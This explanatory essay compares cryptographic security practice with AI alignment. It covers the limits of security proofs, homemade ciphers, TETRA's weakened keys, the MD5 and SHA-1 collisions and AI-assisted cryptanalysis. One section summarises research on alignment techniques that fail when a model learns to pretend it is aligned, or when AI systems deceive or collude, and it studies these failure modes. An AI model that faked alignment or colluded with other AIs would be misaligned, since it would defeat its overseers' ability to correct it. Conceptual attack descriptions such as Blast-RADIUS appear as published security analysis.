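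SSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers, failed in a similar way in 2009. Earlier proofs about its encryption assumed that the receiver takes in a complete ciphertext before accepting or rejecting it. In practice the data arrives in pieces, and the receiver decrypts the first block immediately to learn the packet's length. Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson realised that this allowed an attack the proofs did not cover. An attacker could send an intercepted block as the start of a new packet, then add data a little at a time until the receiver reported an error. The receiver treated 32 bits of the secret text as the packet's length, so the amount of data it waited for revealed those bits. Against the most popular SSH software, the attack worked only about once in 262,000 attempts, and a failed attempt normally cut the connection.

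In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) argue that elegant definitions routinely miss attacks of this sort. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for TLS 1.3, the web's security protocol. Such proofs can catch errors in reasoning, but they can't supply facts about the real system that the model omits.

### When the hash function isn't random

No real hash function is a random oracle, because anyone can read its code and compute its outputs. Cryptographers use the idealisation anyway, since attackers have rarely found a way to exploit the difference.

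The security proof for the *Fiat–Shamir transform* of 1986 depends on treating a hash function as a random oracle. The transform starts from an interactive proof, in which one computer (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that it has carried out a long calculation correctly. The verifier sends random challenges, and a cheating prover gets caught because it can't predict them. Fiat and Shamir removed the need for this exchange by having the prover hash everything it has sent so far and use the result as the next challenge. If the hash function is a random oracle, cheating remains infeasible. Security is difficult to prove without that idealisation, and *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* showed that the usual kind of reduction can't prove it for many well-studied protocols.

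Theorists had already built protocols that were secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) broke a standard protocol, GKR, after applying the transform to it. GKR proves statements about programs, and their attack uses a program that computes the hash function itself, so the program can work out the coming challenge and arrange for a false result to pass. Choosing a different hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can write a new program to suit it. The paper also shows how to turn any program into one that behaves identically but for which a false proof exists.

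The practical danger is disputed. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but "highly contrived", and doesn't expect it to break real systems. The cryptography blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) puts more weight on the warning that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure. Schneier is probably right as long as people write the programs they want checked, but someone who accepts programs from strangers has more reason to worry.

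### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began criticizing security proofs in 2004. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and produces misleading papers. They prefer to call a reduction an "argument" because non-specialists who hear "proof" expect certainty and stop asking questions. Koblitz made the quarrel public in a 2007 magazine article, and *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) links to angry letters from four leading theorists.

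Some of the criticism concerns what theorems mean in practice. In 2006 Bellare published a reduction for NMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a hash function, and concluded that with SHA-1 it was secure for about 2^60 queries. The reduction relied on a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody could feasibly find. Koblitz and Menezes objected that a reduction with such help proves something only if the hash function also resists attackers with similar help, who are stronger than ordinary attackers. By their calculation, the proof then guaranteed security for at most 2^30 queries. Bellare answered that he hadn't expected readers to be unfamiliar with this feature of such theorems, which gives some support to their complaint about how outsiders read them.

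They also think that pursuing proofs can make designs worse. When Hugo Krawczyk modified a key-agreement protocol called MQV, he left out a check on public keys because his proof didn't seem to need it. The check was meant to stop a known attack, which worked on some versions of his protocol.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the critique "utterly wrong". An attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer didn't foresee, so the designer's intuition is worth little. He argued that rigorous analysis, valuable in most fields, is indispensable in cryptography because the behaviour that matters is abnormal by definition. The Bluetooth and SSH proofs suggest that this answer is incomplete, because their reasoning could be rigorous and still depend on somebody's intuition about what to put in the model.

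Damgård replied, more practically, that a reduction can be worth having even if it is too loose to help choose key lengths. The standard method of RSA encryption before OAEP was broken by an attack that used a server's error messages, without solving the RSA problem. Even a very loose reduction to that problem, in a model that let the attacker submit ciphertexts, would have ruled the attack out. Most design mistakes allow shortcuts like this. An ingredient that designers add only to make a proof work may also stop an attack nobody has thought of.

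The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack. They even defend random oracles, arguing that the only known failures were contrived, though they wrote this before the attack on GKR. The theorist Richard Lipton granted in *Breaking provably secure systems* (2010) that Koblitz had made "some serious points". He recalled a colleague who had set out to prove an operating system secure, using a formula that turned out to be true of every possible system.

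It is harder to decide what to do when no proof can be found. Damgård describes an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each one based on what he has read so far. It seems obvious that he learns only the messages sent to those computers, but the natural proof fails for ordinary encryption. A special kind of encryption makes the proof work, but it is much slower and needs fresh keys for every message. Practitioners use the ordinary kind, and Damgård sees nothing wrong with that, provided they understand that they are relying on an unproven intuition.

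## Why not design your own cryptography?

Programmers who need encryption are usually told to use a published scheme that specialists have spent years attacking, rather than invent their own. The reason, known as Schneier's law, is that anyone, from "the most clueless amateur" to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that ..." (Schneier, *Schneier's Law*). A designer's failure to break his own cipher therefore mostly reflects the limits of his skill. It is much harder to make a cipher that nobody else can break, and the only way to find out whether a cipher meets that standard is to let the best cryptographers attack it for years.

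Passing a quick expert review doesn't show that a design is secure either. Schneier, in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, recalls a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and they broke the new version in two days. Schneier worries about the designs that survive a first look, because in most cases nobody looks at them again.

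### Two beginners' ciphers

Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, describes in *Beware of Snake Oil* (1991) an encryption scheme he devised in college in the early 1970s. It added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the plaintext. This hid which letters were common, so he thought even governments couldn't read the output. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in simple code-breaking. The scheme is weak because an ordinary pseudorandom generator computes each number from the ones before. An attacker who knows a little of the plaintext can subtract it from the ciphertext, recover some of the numbers and calculate the rest.

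Zimmermann designed his own cipher, Bass-O-Matic, for the first version of PGP. Hughes (1993), in *VinCrypt*, remembered thinking "snake oil" when he first saw it. Over lunch at a conference in 1991, Eli Biham, one of the cryptographers who later broke Magenta, pointed out serious weaknesses in Bass-O-Matic, and Zimmermann replaced it with a published cipher.

Another cipher that beginners often invent combines the text with a short repeating key by an operation called *XOR*. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same key twice restores the original, so one short routine can both encrypt and decrypt. Suppose the key is CAT and the message begins "Dear". Computers store each character as eight bits:

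| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | D = 01000100 | e = 01100101 | a = 01100001 | r = 01110010 |
| Key | C = 01000011 | A = 01000001 | T = 01010100 | C = 01000011 |
| Ciphertext | 00000111 | 00100100 | 00110101 | 00110001 |

The bottom row looks like noise, but XORing it with the plaintext gives back the key. An attacker who guesses that the message opens with "Dear" gets C, A, T and then C again, which suggests that the key has three letters. He tries CAT on the rest of the message, which decrypts to English.

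If the attacker can't guess how the message begins, he can slide the ciphertext along a copy of itself and count the places where the two match. The count jumps whenever the shift is a multiple of the key's length, because letters that match in the plaintext then also match in the ciphertext. Once he knows the key has three letters, he can treat every third character as a message encrypted with a single key letter, in which the characters that stand for common letters still appear often.

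XOR itself isn't at fault. Many respected ciphers, known as *stream ciphers*, use a short key to generate a long *keystream* and XOR it with the plaintext. They are safe as long as nobody can predict the keystream and nobody uses the same part of it twice.

### Homemade schemes in real products

The designers of WEP, which protected early Wi-Fi networks, chose a stream cipher that was well regarded at the time, RC4, but used it incorrectly. WEP generated each packet's keystream from the network's key and a 24-bit number that it sent openly. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, and if devices pick them at random, the chance that two packets share one passes 50 per cent after about 4,800 packets. An eavesdropper who XORs two packets with the same number cancels the keystream and gets the XOR of their plaintexts. A separate flaw in the way WEP fed its key to RC4 exposed the key, and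 by 2007 researchers could recover it in under a minute. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the retailer TJX had been relying on WEP when thieves stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards.

The Open Smart Grid Protocol, which connects electricity meters, used a homemade function called the OMA digest to show that messages were genuine. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, quotes researchers who recovered the digest's key with 13 queries. A more sophisticated attack needed 4 queries and about 2^25 simple operations. The designers had derived the encryption key from the digest's key, so the attacks also exposed the contents of messages.

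TETRA is a radio standard that the European standards body ETSI published in 1995. Police forces, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use it. ETSI kept its encryption algorithms secret and showed them only to manufacturers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted several of the algorithms from a Motorola radio and published the first detailed outside analysis of TETRA's security in *All cops are broadcasting*.

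The specification gives each of TETRA's four main ciphers an 80-bit key. One of them, TEA1, reduces that key to 32 bits before encrypting, so the keystream depends only on those 32 bits and on public information such as the time. An ordinary graphics card tried all 2^32 values in about 52 seconds. Searching all 80-bit keys at that speed would take about 460 million years. Midnight Blue, the researchers' company, warned that an attacker could listen to security staff at airports and harbours and forge commands that open circuit breakers in substations.

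TEA1's weakness was not a beginner's mistake. Midnight Blue points out that the compression step serves only to weaken the key, and calls it a backdoor. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that ETSI rejects the word and says export controls determined the cipher's strength. Export rules may well explain the weakening, but operators who read "80-bit key" in the specification had no way to check that figure. Others also found the problem despite the secrecy. Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers in Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and spotted the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* recounts that ETSI decided to publish the algorithms only after they had been reverse-engineered.

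Many operators couldn't simply switch to a stronger cipher. When Zetter pressed ETSI's representative on this in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, he replied that everything was under export control. The usual advice was therefore to add end-to-end encryption on top of TETRA's own. In 2025 the same researchers extracted one such added layer from a popular Sepura radio. According to WHY2025 (2025), the Dutch hacker event where they presented it, one variant deliberately reduces its 128-bit key to 56 bits, the size of a DES key. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, notes that it is unclear who uses this variant, or whether they know its key is shortened.

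Using this variant on top of TEA1 would make a network hardly more secure than using the stronger layer alone. An attacker can check guesses at the TEA1 key against routine signalling messages, which the second layer doesn't encrypt. He could therefore find that key first, in at most 2^32 steps, and then break the other layer in at most 2^56. As with the two halves of Magenta's key, the steps add instead of multiplying, so the total is barely more than 2^56.

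### When layers add strength

Yudkowsky thinks that stacking weak schemes is close to useless. In MIRI's dialogue, someone applies twenty clever amateur codes in sequence, reasoning that they can't all be breakable, and an NSA intern cracks the result in an afternoon.

For some codes he is clearly right. Twenty layers of XOR, each with its own three-letter key, are the same as one layer with a single three-letter key. Giving the keys different lengths makes the combined key longer, but the code is still weak. If the lengths are the first twenty prime numbers, the combined key takes more than 10^26 letters to repeat, but an attacker can still describe all the layers together with a set of linear equations. About 620 consecutive letters of known plaintext are enough to calculate everything else.

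Stronger layers can also disappoint. Encrypting twice with DES, under two independent keys, gives 2^112 pairs of keys to try. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a shortcut now known as the *meet-in-the-middle attack*:

1. The attacker takes a known plaintext block, encrypts it under all 2^56 possible first keys and stores the results.
2. He takes the matching ciphertext and decrypts it under all 2^56 possible second keys.
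3. He looks for a value that appears on both sides. About 2^48 wrong pairs of keys will also match by chance, and a second known block eliminates nearly all of them.

The attack takes about 2^57 steps, only twice as many as a search for a single DES key, although the table would fill about an exabyte. Meijer and colleagues used the same idea against TETRA's scheme for hiding radio identities and recovered a 64-bit secret in about 2^40 steps.

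A third layer of DES was worth adding, because the same attack on triple DES takes about 2^112 steps. Banks relied on triple DES for decades. AES is also a stack of weak layers, since any one of its rounds would be easy to break alone. So Yudkowsky's example is too pessimistic as a general rule about layers. The amateur hasn't analyzed how his twenty codes interact, whereas the designers of AES chose each round to make up for the others' weaknesses.

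Ueli Maurer and James Massey proved in 1993 that, even without that analysis, a cascade of ciphers with independent keys is at least as hard to break as the first cipher in it. The proof is a reduction: anyone who can break the cascade can also break the first cipher alone, by taking a message encrypted with it, adding the other layers under random keys, and running the same attack. The keys must be independent, because otherwise a later layer may undo an earlier one, as a second XOR with the same key does.

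Maurer and Massey showed by counterexample that a cascade can be weaker than its strongest cipher. The first cipher may turn ordinary messages into the kind of input that a later cipher handles badly. A cascade is as strong as its strongest cipher when the order of the layers makes no difference, as with stream ciphers that XOR their keystreams onto the text.

These guarantees are of little use to someone with twenty amateur codes, because a system at least as strong as a weak cipher may still be weak. They matter to someone who has one good scheme and fears that it will fail. Browsers now protect many web connections with a hybrid, which runs an older elliptic-curve key exchange alongside the post-quantum ML-KEM and mixes both results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Quantum computers threaten the older method, and researchers have had far fewer years to attack the newer one.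 In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid that paired an elliptic-curve exchange with the smallest version of SIKE. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic-curve exchange still protected the recorded test traffic.

Hybrids work because the two halves rest on different mathematics, so a discovery that breaks one is unlikely to break the other. Yudkowsky illustrates this with seven decryption keys hidden in seven places on a disk. A thief who has found a way to read the first two can probably read the whole disk, so the other five won't delay him much. Yudkowsky accepts extra layers as a fallback behind a main defence that should hold by itself, provided they don't make the system harder to understand.

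### No standard method to adopt

A programmer who follows Schneier's rule can use AES, but AI developers have no alignment method that is as well trusted. The closest they have to a common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of what they prefer. But RLHF is common because it is cheap and makes models more useful, and its weaknesses are well known. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

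Companies therefore design their own methods and publish only part of what they do. In a related technique, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model rates outputs according to written principles. Dung and Mai note that it is not publicly known whether OpenAI used RLAIF on the models in a well-known misalignment experiment.

These companies can't follow the rule against inventing their own methods, because they have no established ones to adopt instead. At most, they can be expected to disclose their methods and let outsiders look for the conditions in which those methods fail, as NIST required of AES entrants. Even then, they are in a worse position than cryptographers in the 1990s, who could recommend triple DES while the AES competition ran.

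In the meantime developers combine several imperfect methods, which is called *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai show how much this protection depends on whether the methods fail independently. If each of ten methods has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance that all ten fail is still 10 per cent. If even 1 per cent of cases defeat every method, the combined risk is at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures.

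They then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. RLHF, RLAIF and a third technique, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, turned out to share five of the seven:

- AI capabilities increase very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes the model behave badly in general.
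- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training and carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

All three train the same kind of neural network with feedback on its outputs, so stacking them looks uncomfortably like stacking XOR ciphers.

Debate and representation engineering overlap less in the conditions that defeat them. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. *Representation engineering* finds and changes patterns inside the network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that it withstands most of the conditions that defeat debate. Neither works on a model that carries the wrong lesson into new situations. The only one of the seven techniques that does is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing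 goals. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

These are reasoned judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together. Their table is inconsistent with their text on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion between AI systems. Cryptographers can make two keys independent by generating each at random, but nobody has a comparable way to make two alignment methods independent. Dung and Mai also knew of no state-of-the-art model that had been through debate training.

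## How did MD5 and SHA-1 break, and how much warning was there?

MD5 and SHA-1 were for years the world's most widely used hash functions. Ronald Rivest of MIT designed MD5 in 1991, and NIST made SHA-1 a standard in 1995. Browsers, software updates and login systems relied on them to tell genuine files and messages from forgeries. Researchers broke both functions publicly and in stages, so users had years to replace them, but many didn't.

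### One block at a time

Both functions cut a message into 64-byte blocks. They keep a running value called the *state*, which is 128 bits long in MD5 and 160 bits in SHA-1, and which starts at a fixed, published value. A routine called the *compression function* mixes the first block into the state, then mixes the second block into the result, and so on. The state after the last block is the hash.

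MD5's compression function splits the block into 16 words of 32 bits and changes the state in 64 steps, using one word in each. SHA-1 takes 80 steps. It first expands the 16 words to 80, making each new word by XORing earlier words and rotating the result by one bit, so a change to one bit of the message affects many steps.

Once two messages of the same length reach the same internal state, their states stay identical as long as their remaining blocks are identical. An attacker therefore needs only a short stretch in which the messages differ, and can then add any data after it, provided both messages get the same data.

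Karpman (2017), in *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, starts from a simple idea: fix the difference between two messages, then try many pairs until the hashes agree. With a badly chosen difference this would take forever, so a *differential attack* needs some preparation:

1. The attacker chooses a pattern of differences, usually a small number of flipped bits.
2. He works out a path, a plan of how the differences should spread through the state and then cancel. In SHA-1, for example, further flips in the next five steps can cancel a single flipped bit.
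3. He lists the conditions for the path. Each cancellation works only if certain bits of the state have the right values.
4. He chooses message words that meet the conditions in the early steps, where he controls the state directly. Then he tries many messages until one happens to meet the rest.

An attacker who leaves k conditions of a differential path to chance needs about 2^k attempts. Cryptanalysts improve the attack by finding a path with fewer conditions or a way to satisfy more of them directly. The best-known collisions for MD5 and SHA-1 both use two blocks. The first block leaves a small difference in the state, and the second produces the opposite difference. The two cancel because the compression function ends by adding the old state to the new one.

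### What each attack can forge

An attacker who can find collisions can't necessarily forge everything that depends on the hash function. Cryptographers distinguish three attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker finds | Uses at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Two messages that begin identically, differ in a short random-looking stretch and have the same hash | Documents that he prepares himself and asks someone to sign; backup and version-control systems that identify files by hash |
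| Chosen-prefix collision | Endings that give the same hash to two messages with different beginnings of his choice | Certificates, encryption keys and login messages |
| Preimage | An input that matches a hash he didn't choose | Stored passwords; signatures on files that other people wrote |

A collision can be harmful even when the differing bytes are gibberish, because in some file formats a few bytes can act as a switch. An attacker can build two colliding PDFs that both contain the same two pictures, and the differing bytes determine which picture appears.

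A preimage is much harder to find than a collision because the attacker has to match a given hash instead of choosing both inputs. The best published preimage attack on MD5 takes about 2^123 steps, compared with 2^128 for brute force. The difficulty of finding preimages is why NIST (2022) could keep a 2015 policy of telling federal agencies to stop making new signatures with SHA-1 but letting them use it to check old ones.

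### MD5

In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found that MD5's compression function could turn two different starting states into the same result. MD5 itself always uses the same starting state, so this flaw didn't let them produce a collision in the full hash. Three years later Hans Dobbertin found two blocks that collided from the same starting state, though not the one MD5 uses. The search took about ten hours on a PC. He advised against using MD5 in new signature systems.

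In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced collisions for the full MD5 function, which took them about an hour to find on a large IBM machine. By 2017, according to Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, a smartphone could find a collision in 30 seconds.

The web depends on companies called *certificate authorities*, which sign certificates stating that a public key belongs to a particular site. A browser accepts any certificate signed by an authority it trusts, and it accepts a new authority if a trusted one has signed a certificate for it. In December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had made themselves a certificate authority without anyone's permission.

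A team of researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary website and one for a certificate authority. They bought the ordinary one from RapidSSL, a commercial certificate authority, and copied its signature to the other. To compute the collision in advance, they had to predict everything RapidSSL would write at the start of the certificate, including the serial number and the time of issue. They could predict both because RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and took exactly six seconds to issue one. Each collision took 200 PlayStation 3 consoles a day or two to compute, and the fourth attempt succeeded. All major browsers would have trusted the resulting certificate, and its owner could have used it to impersonate any secure website. As a precaution, the team gave it an expiry date in the past.

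The makers of Flame, an espionage program, used the same kind of collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which let them disguise Flame as a Windows update. They could do this because a Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates with MD5. Security companies discovered Flame in 2012, after it had infected computers in the Middle East. The forged certificate was dated February 2010, so Flame's makers may have had it for two years before anyone noticed.

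In 2024, twelve years after Flame, Goldberg, Haller and colleagues used a chosen-prefix collision to attack RADIUS, a protocol that routers, company Wi-Fi networks and internet providers use to ask a central server whether to let someone in. To show that a reply is genuine, the server attaches an MD5 hash computed from the reply followed by a secret it shares with the device that asked. The collision let the researchers forge replies without knowing the secret (*RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*, 2024). A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *RADIUS Vulnerability* (2024) recalled Flame.

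The attacker sits on the network between a RADIUS client and server and tries to log in with a wrong password. He adds bytes to the request that the server will copy into its refusal. He has calculated those bytes so that the refusal and a forged acceptance bring MD5 to the same state. The secret comes next in both, so the server's hash for the refusal is also correct for the acceptance. The researchers needed a few minutes to compute each collision. Cloudflare's *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack* explains that the attacker could then take control of a network's equipment and the traffic passing through it.

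### SHA-1

SHA-1 produces a 160-bit hash, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 steps. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. The break was theoretical, but NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011.

Four years later, many websites still had SHA-1 certificates. In *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015) reported a collision in the compression function, found after ten days on 64 graphics processors. Dobbertin had given much the same warning about MD5. Certificate authorities and browser makers were then voting on whether to allow new SHA-1 certificates for another year. Stevens and colleagues urged them to reject the extension, estimating that a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing. The sponsor withdrew the proposal. Google's Chrome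 browser stopped accepting public SHA-1 certificates in January 2017.

The next month, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published the first full collision, known as SHAttered, in *The first collision for full SHA-1*. They produced two PDFs with the same hash after about 2^63 SHA-1 computations. The main part of the work would have taken 110 graphics processors a year. Brute force would have needed 12 million processors for the same time.

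A chosen-prefix collision followed in January 2020. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, applied it to PGP, whose users sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. They made two keys under different names, so that a signature on one would also be valid for the other. Schneier on Security's *New SHA-1 Attack* (2020) reports that the attack took about 2^63.4 steps, which cost $45,000 at the rental prices of the time, compared with $11,000 for an ordinary collision. Leurent and Peyrin paid $75,000 for two months on 900 graphics processors, because prices had been higher and they wasted some time. An older version of the popular program GnuPG still used SHA-1 by default to confirm identities.

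In 2022 NIST required all federal use of SHA-1 to end by 31 December 2030, almost 26 years after Wang's attack.

### Why users moved so late

| | First published weakness | Practical collision | Practical chosen-prefix collision | First known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1993, in the compression function | 2004, after 11 years | 2007, after 14 years | 2012, after 19 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005, in the full function | 2017, after 12 years | 2020, after 15 years | None known |

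Browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates just before the first SHA-1 collision, and nobody is known to have forged such a certificate. MD5's users, by contrast, kept relying on it for years after a practical break.

People were slow to replace MD5 and SHA-1 partly because they waited for a demonstrated attack. Stevens and colleagues say that many companies were reluctant to replace SHA-1 because a collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. Even a demonstration often persuaded only the users whose product it affected. Sotirov and colleagues point out that MD5 had been broken since 2004 and that the theory of an attack on certificate authorities had been public since 2007, yet authorities were still signing with MD5 at the end of 2008. RADIUS kept MD5 for another sixteen years, partly because experts didn't think anyone could fit a collision into its messages. Security Boulevard's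 *‘Blast-RADIUS’ Critical Bug Blows Up IT Vacation Plans* (2024) reports that the Blast-RADIUS attack worked on nearly all implementations that used the older login methods.

The people who could fix the problem also weren't always the ones at risk. A forged certificate authority endangers every website, including those that bought their certificates from other companies. The 2008 team surveyed 30,000 certificates and found that about 9,000 used MD5. RapidSSL had issued 97 per cent of those. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for these certificates within hours of the announcement, so it could evidently have done so much earlier.

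RADIUS was harder to repair because its designers had built MD5 into the protocol, so network owners couldn't select a better hash function in the settings. Equipment from different manufacturers also had to keep working together.

### A price that fell in public

Users of SHA-1 could follow its decline because cryptanalysts expressed their progress as a number. The estimated work for a collision began at 2^80 and fell to 2^69 in 2005 and about 2^61 by 2020. Anyone could convert those figures into the cost of an attack in dollars. AI developers have no comparable figure for how close an alignment method is to failing.

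In 2012 Schneier published an estimate that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $2.77 million in rented computing that year and $43,000 by 2021. The forecast assumed that the price would halve every eighteen months as computers improved, which implies roughly $70,000 for 2020. The actual price in 2020 was $11,000. It fell faster than forecast because the attack improved along with the computers. Someone using such a forecast to decide when to replace a system should therefore leave a wide margin.

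The forecast was possible only because researchers kept refining the same differential attack. SIKE's break came without such warning, because the attack used mathematics that SIKE's analysts hadn't been tracking. Like a security margin, a published estimate of the computation an attack needs reflects only known methods.

### Attacks found with AI

Until recently only a small community of specialists could do serious cryptanalysis. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, the lattice-based candidate in NIST's signature contest. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Its supervisor was not a lattice expert and mostly helped organise the project.

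HAWK's public key is a disguised version of a well-known lattice, and the private key removes the disguise. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions. They hadn't found one that applied to HAWK, and Mythos did. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) lists the effect on each version:

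| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic describes this as halving the key strength, although by these estimates the exponents fell by 28 to 41 per cent. HAWK-256 went straight from being difficult to break to being breakable in under four hours on a 96-core server. The two versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, but the weaker one no longer met its 128-bit goal.

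The AI seems to have brought the discovery forward only slightly. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing.

Mythos also made the best attack on seven rounds of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts and covers no more rounds than before, so the security margin hasn't changed. The gains against SHA-1 were less than tenfold. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) finds it more significant that the model found no stronger attack on AES. He argues that language models won't break established ciphers or hash functions, because designers remove the mathematical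 structure that a clever argument could exploit. That leaves mostly differential cryptanalysis, which people have explored for decades.

The contrast between HAWK and AES supports him, but Anthropic's preliminary work on LEA, a cipher for small devices, fits less well. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took 2^86 steps. Anthropic says Mythos found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the company has not yet published the details. The full cipher is unaffected. Still, an attack on an ordinary cipher went from theoretical to practical in a single step. SHA-1's users had more warning because the computation needed to attack it fell gradually.

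Other results have been further from systems in use. In November the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with academic researchers, cut the computation needed for an attack on signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys by a factor of 1,600. The attack works when the attacker controls about half of the signed block, and RSA keys of that length are already retired. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that coding agents helped to factor an 862-bit RSA number and, sixteen days later, an 896-bit one. They adapted a known algorithm to run on many graphics processors, without new mathematics.

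At the end of November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that the algorithm applies only to variants nobody uses. A review group of 21 cryptographers said the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Anthropic nevertheless said the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with this kind of structure. The flaws in MD5's compression function were also harmless by themselves, so it would be unwise to ignore this result just because it is harmless on its own.

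Nobody has yet shown that AI has shortened the time between a theoretical and a practical break of any widely used scheme. AI has made searching for attacks easier and opened it to people without specialist training, but checking the results is still slow. Mythos found its AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well language models attack ciphers, avoids this problem by counting only attacks that a program can run successfully against fresh random keys.

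Replacing a broken scheme can take far longer than finding the break. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), but Anthropic had told them about the attack in June and no product depended on HAWK. Removing SHA-1 from American government systems will have taken a quarter of a century. Yevgeniy Dodis, a cryptographer at New York University, recommends that organisations run several types of encryption at once so that they can quickly replace any that fails.

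They would still need to hear about the break. The Standard also relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, for fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Stopping may prevent a dangerous discovery, but the company also won't find weaknesses it could have warned others about. If another developer continues the work in secret, the true cost of an attack could fall while the published figure stays the same.

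## What if a break exposes messages already sent?

A company that replaces a weak hash function in time is safe from forgeries that become possible later. Replacing a weak encryption method protects only the messages sent from then on, because an attacker may have kept copies of the earlier ones.

In a *harvest now, decrypt later* attack, someone records encrypted traffic today and stores it until they have a quantum computer that can break it. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) points out that recording the traffic requires only network access and enough storage, not skill in cryptanalysis. The victim can't recall the copies or protect them with a later upgrade. Some failures of AI alignment might be just as irreversible.

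### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. An RSA public key contains a number N, which the owner made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating pattern, as this example with N = 15 shows:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7. Take its successive powers and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again.
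2. Since the pattern repeats every four steps, 7^4 − 1 must be a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
3. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. These are the secret primes.

If a starting number doesn't give the factors, the attacker tries another. For a 2048-bit N, an ordinary computer would never reach the end of the pattern. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the exponents at once. It then cancels most of the possible results, so a measurement gives a good clue to the pattern's length.

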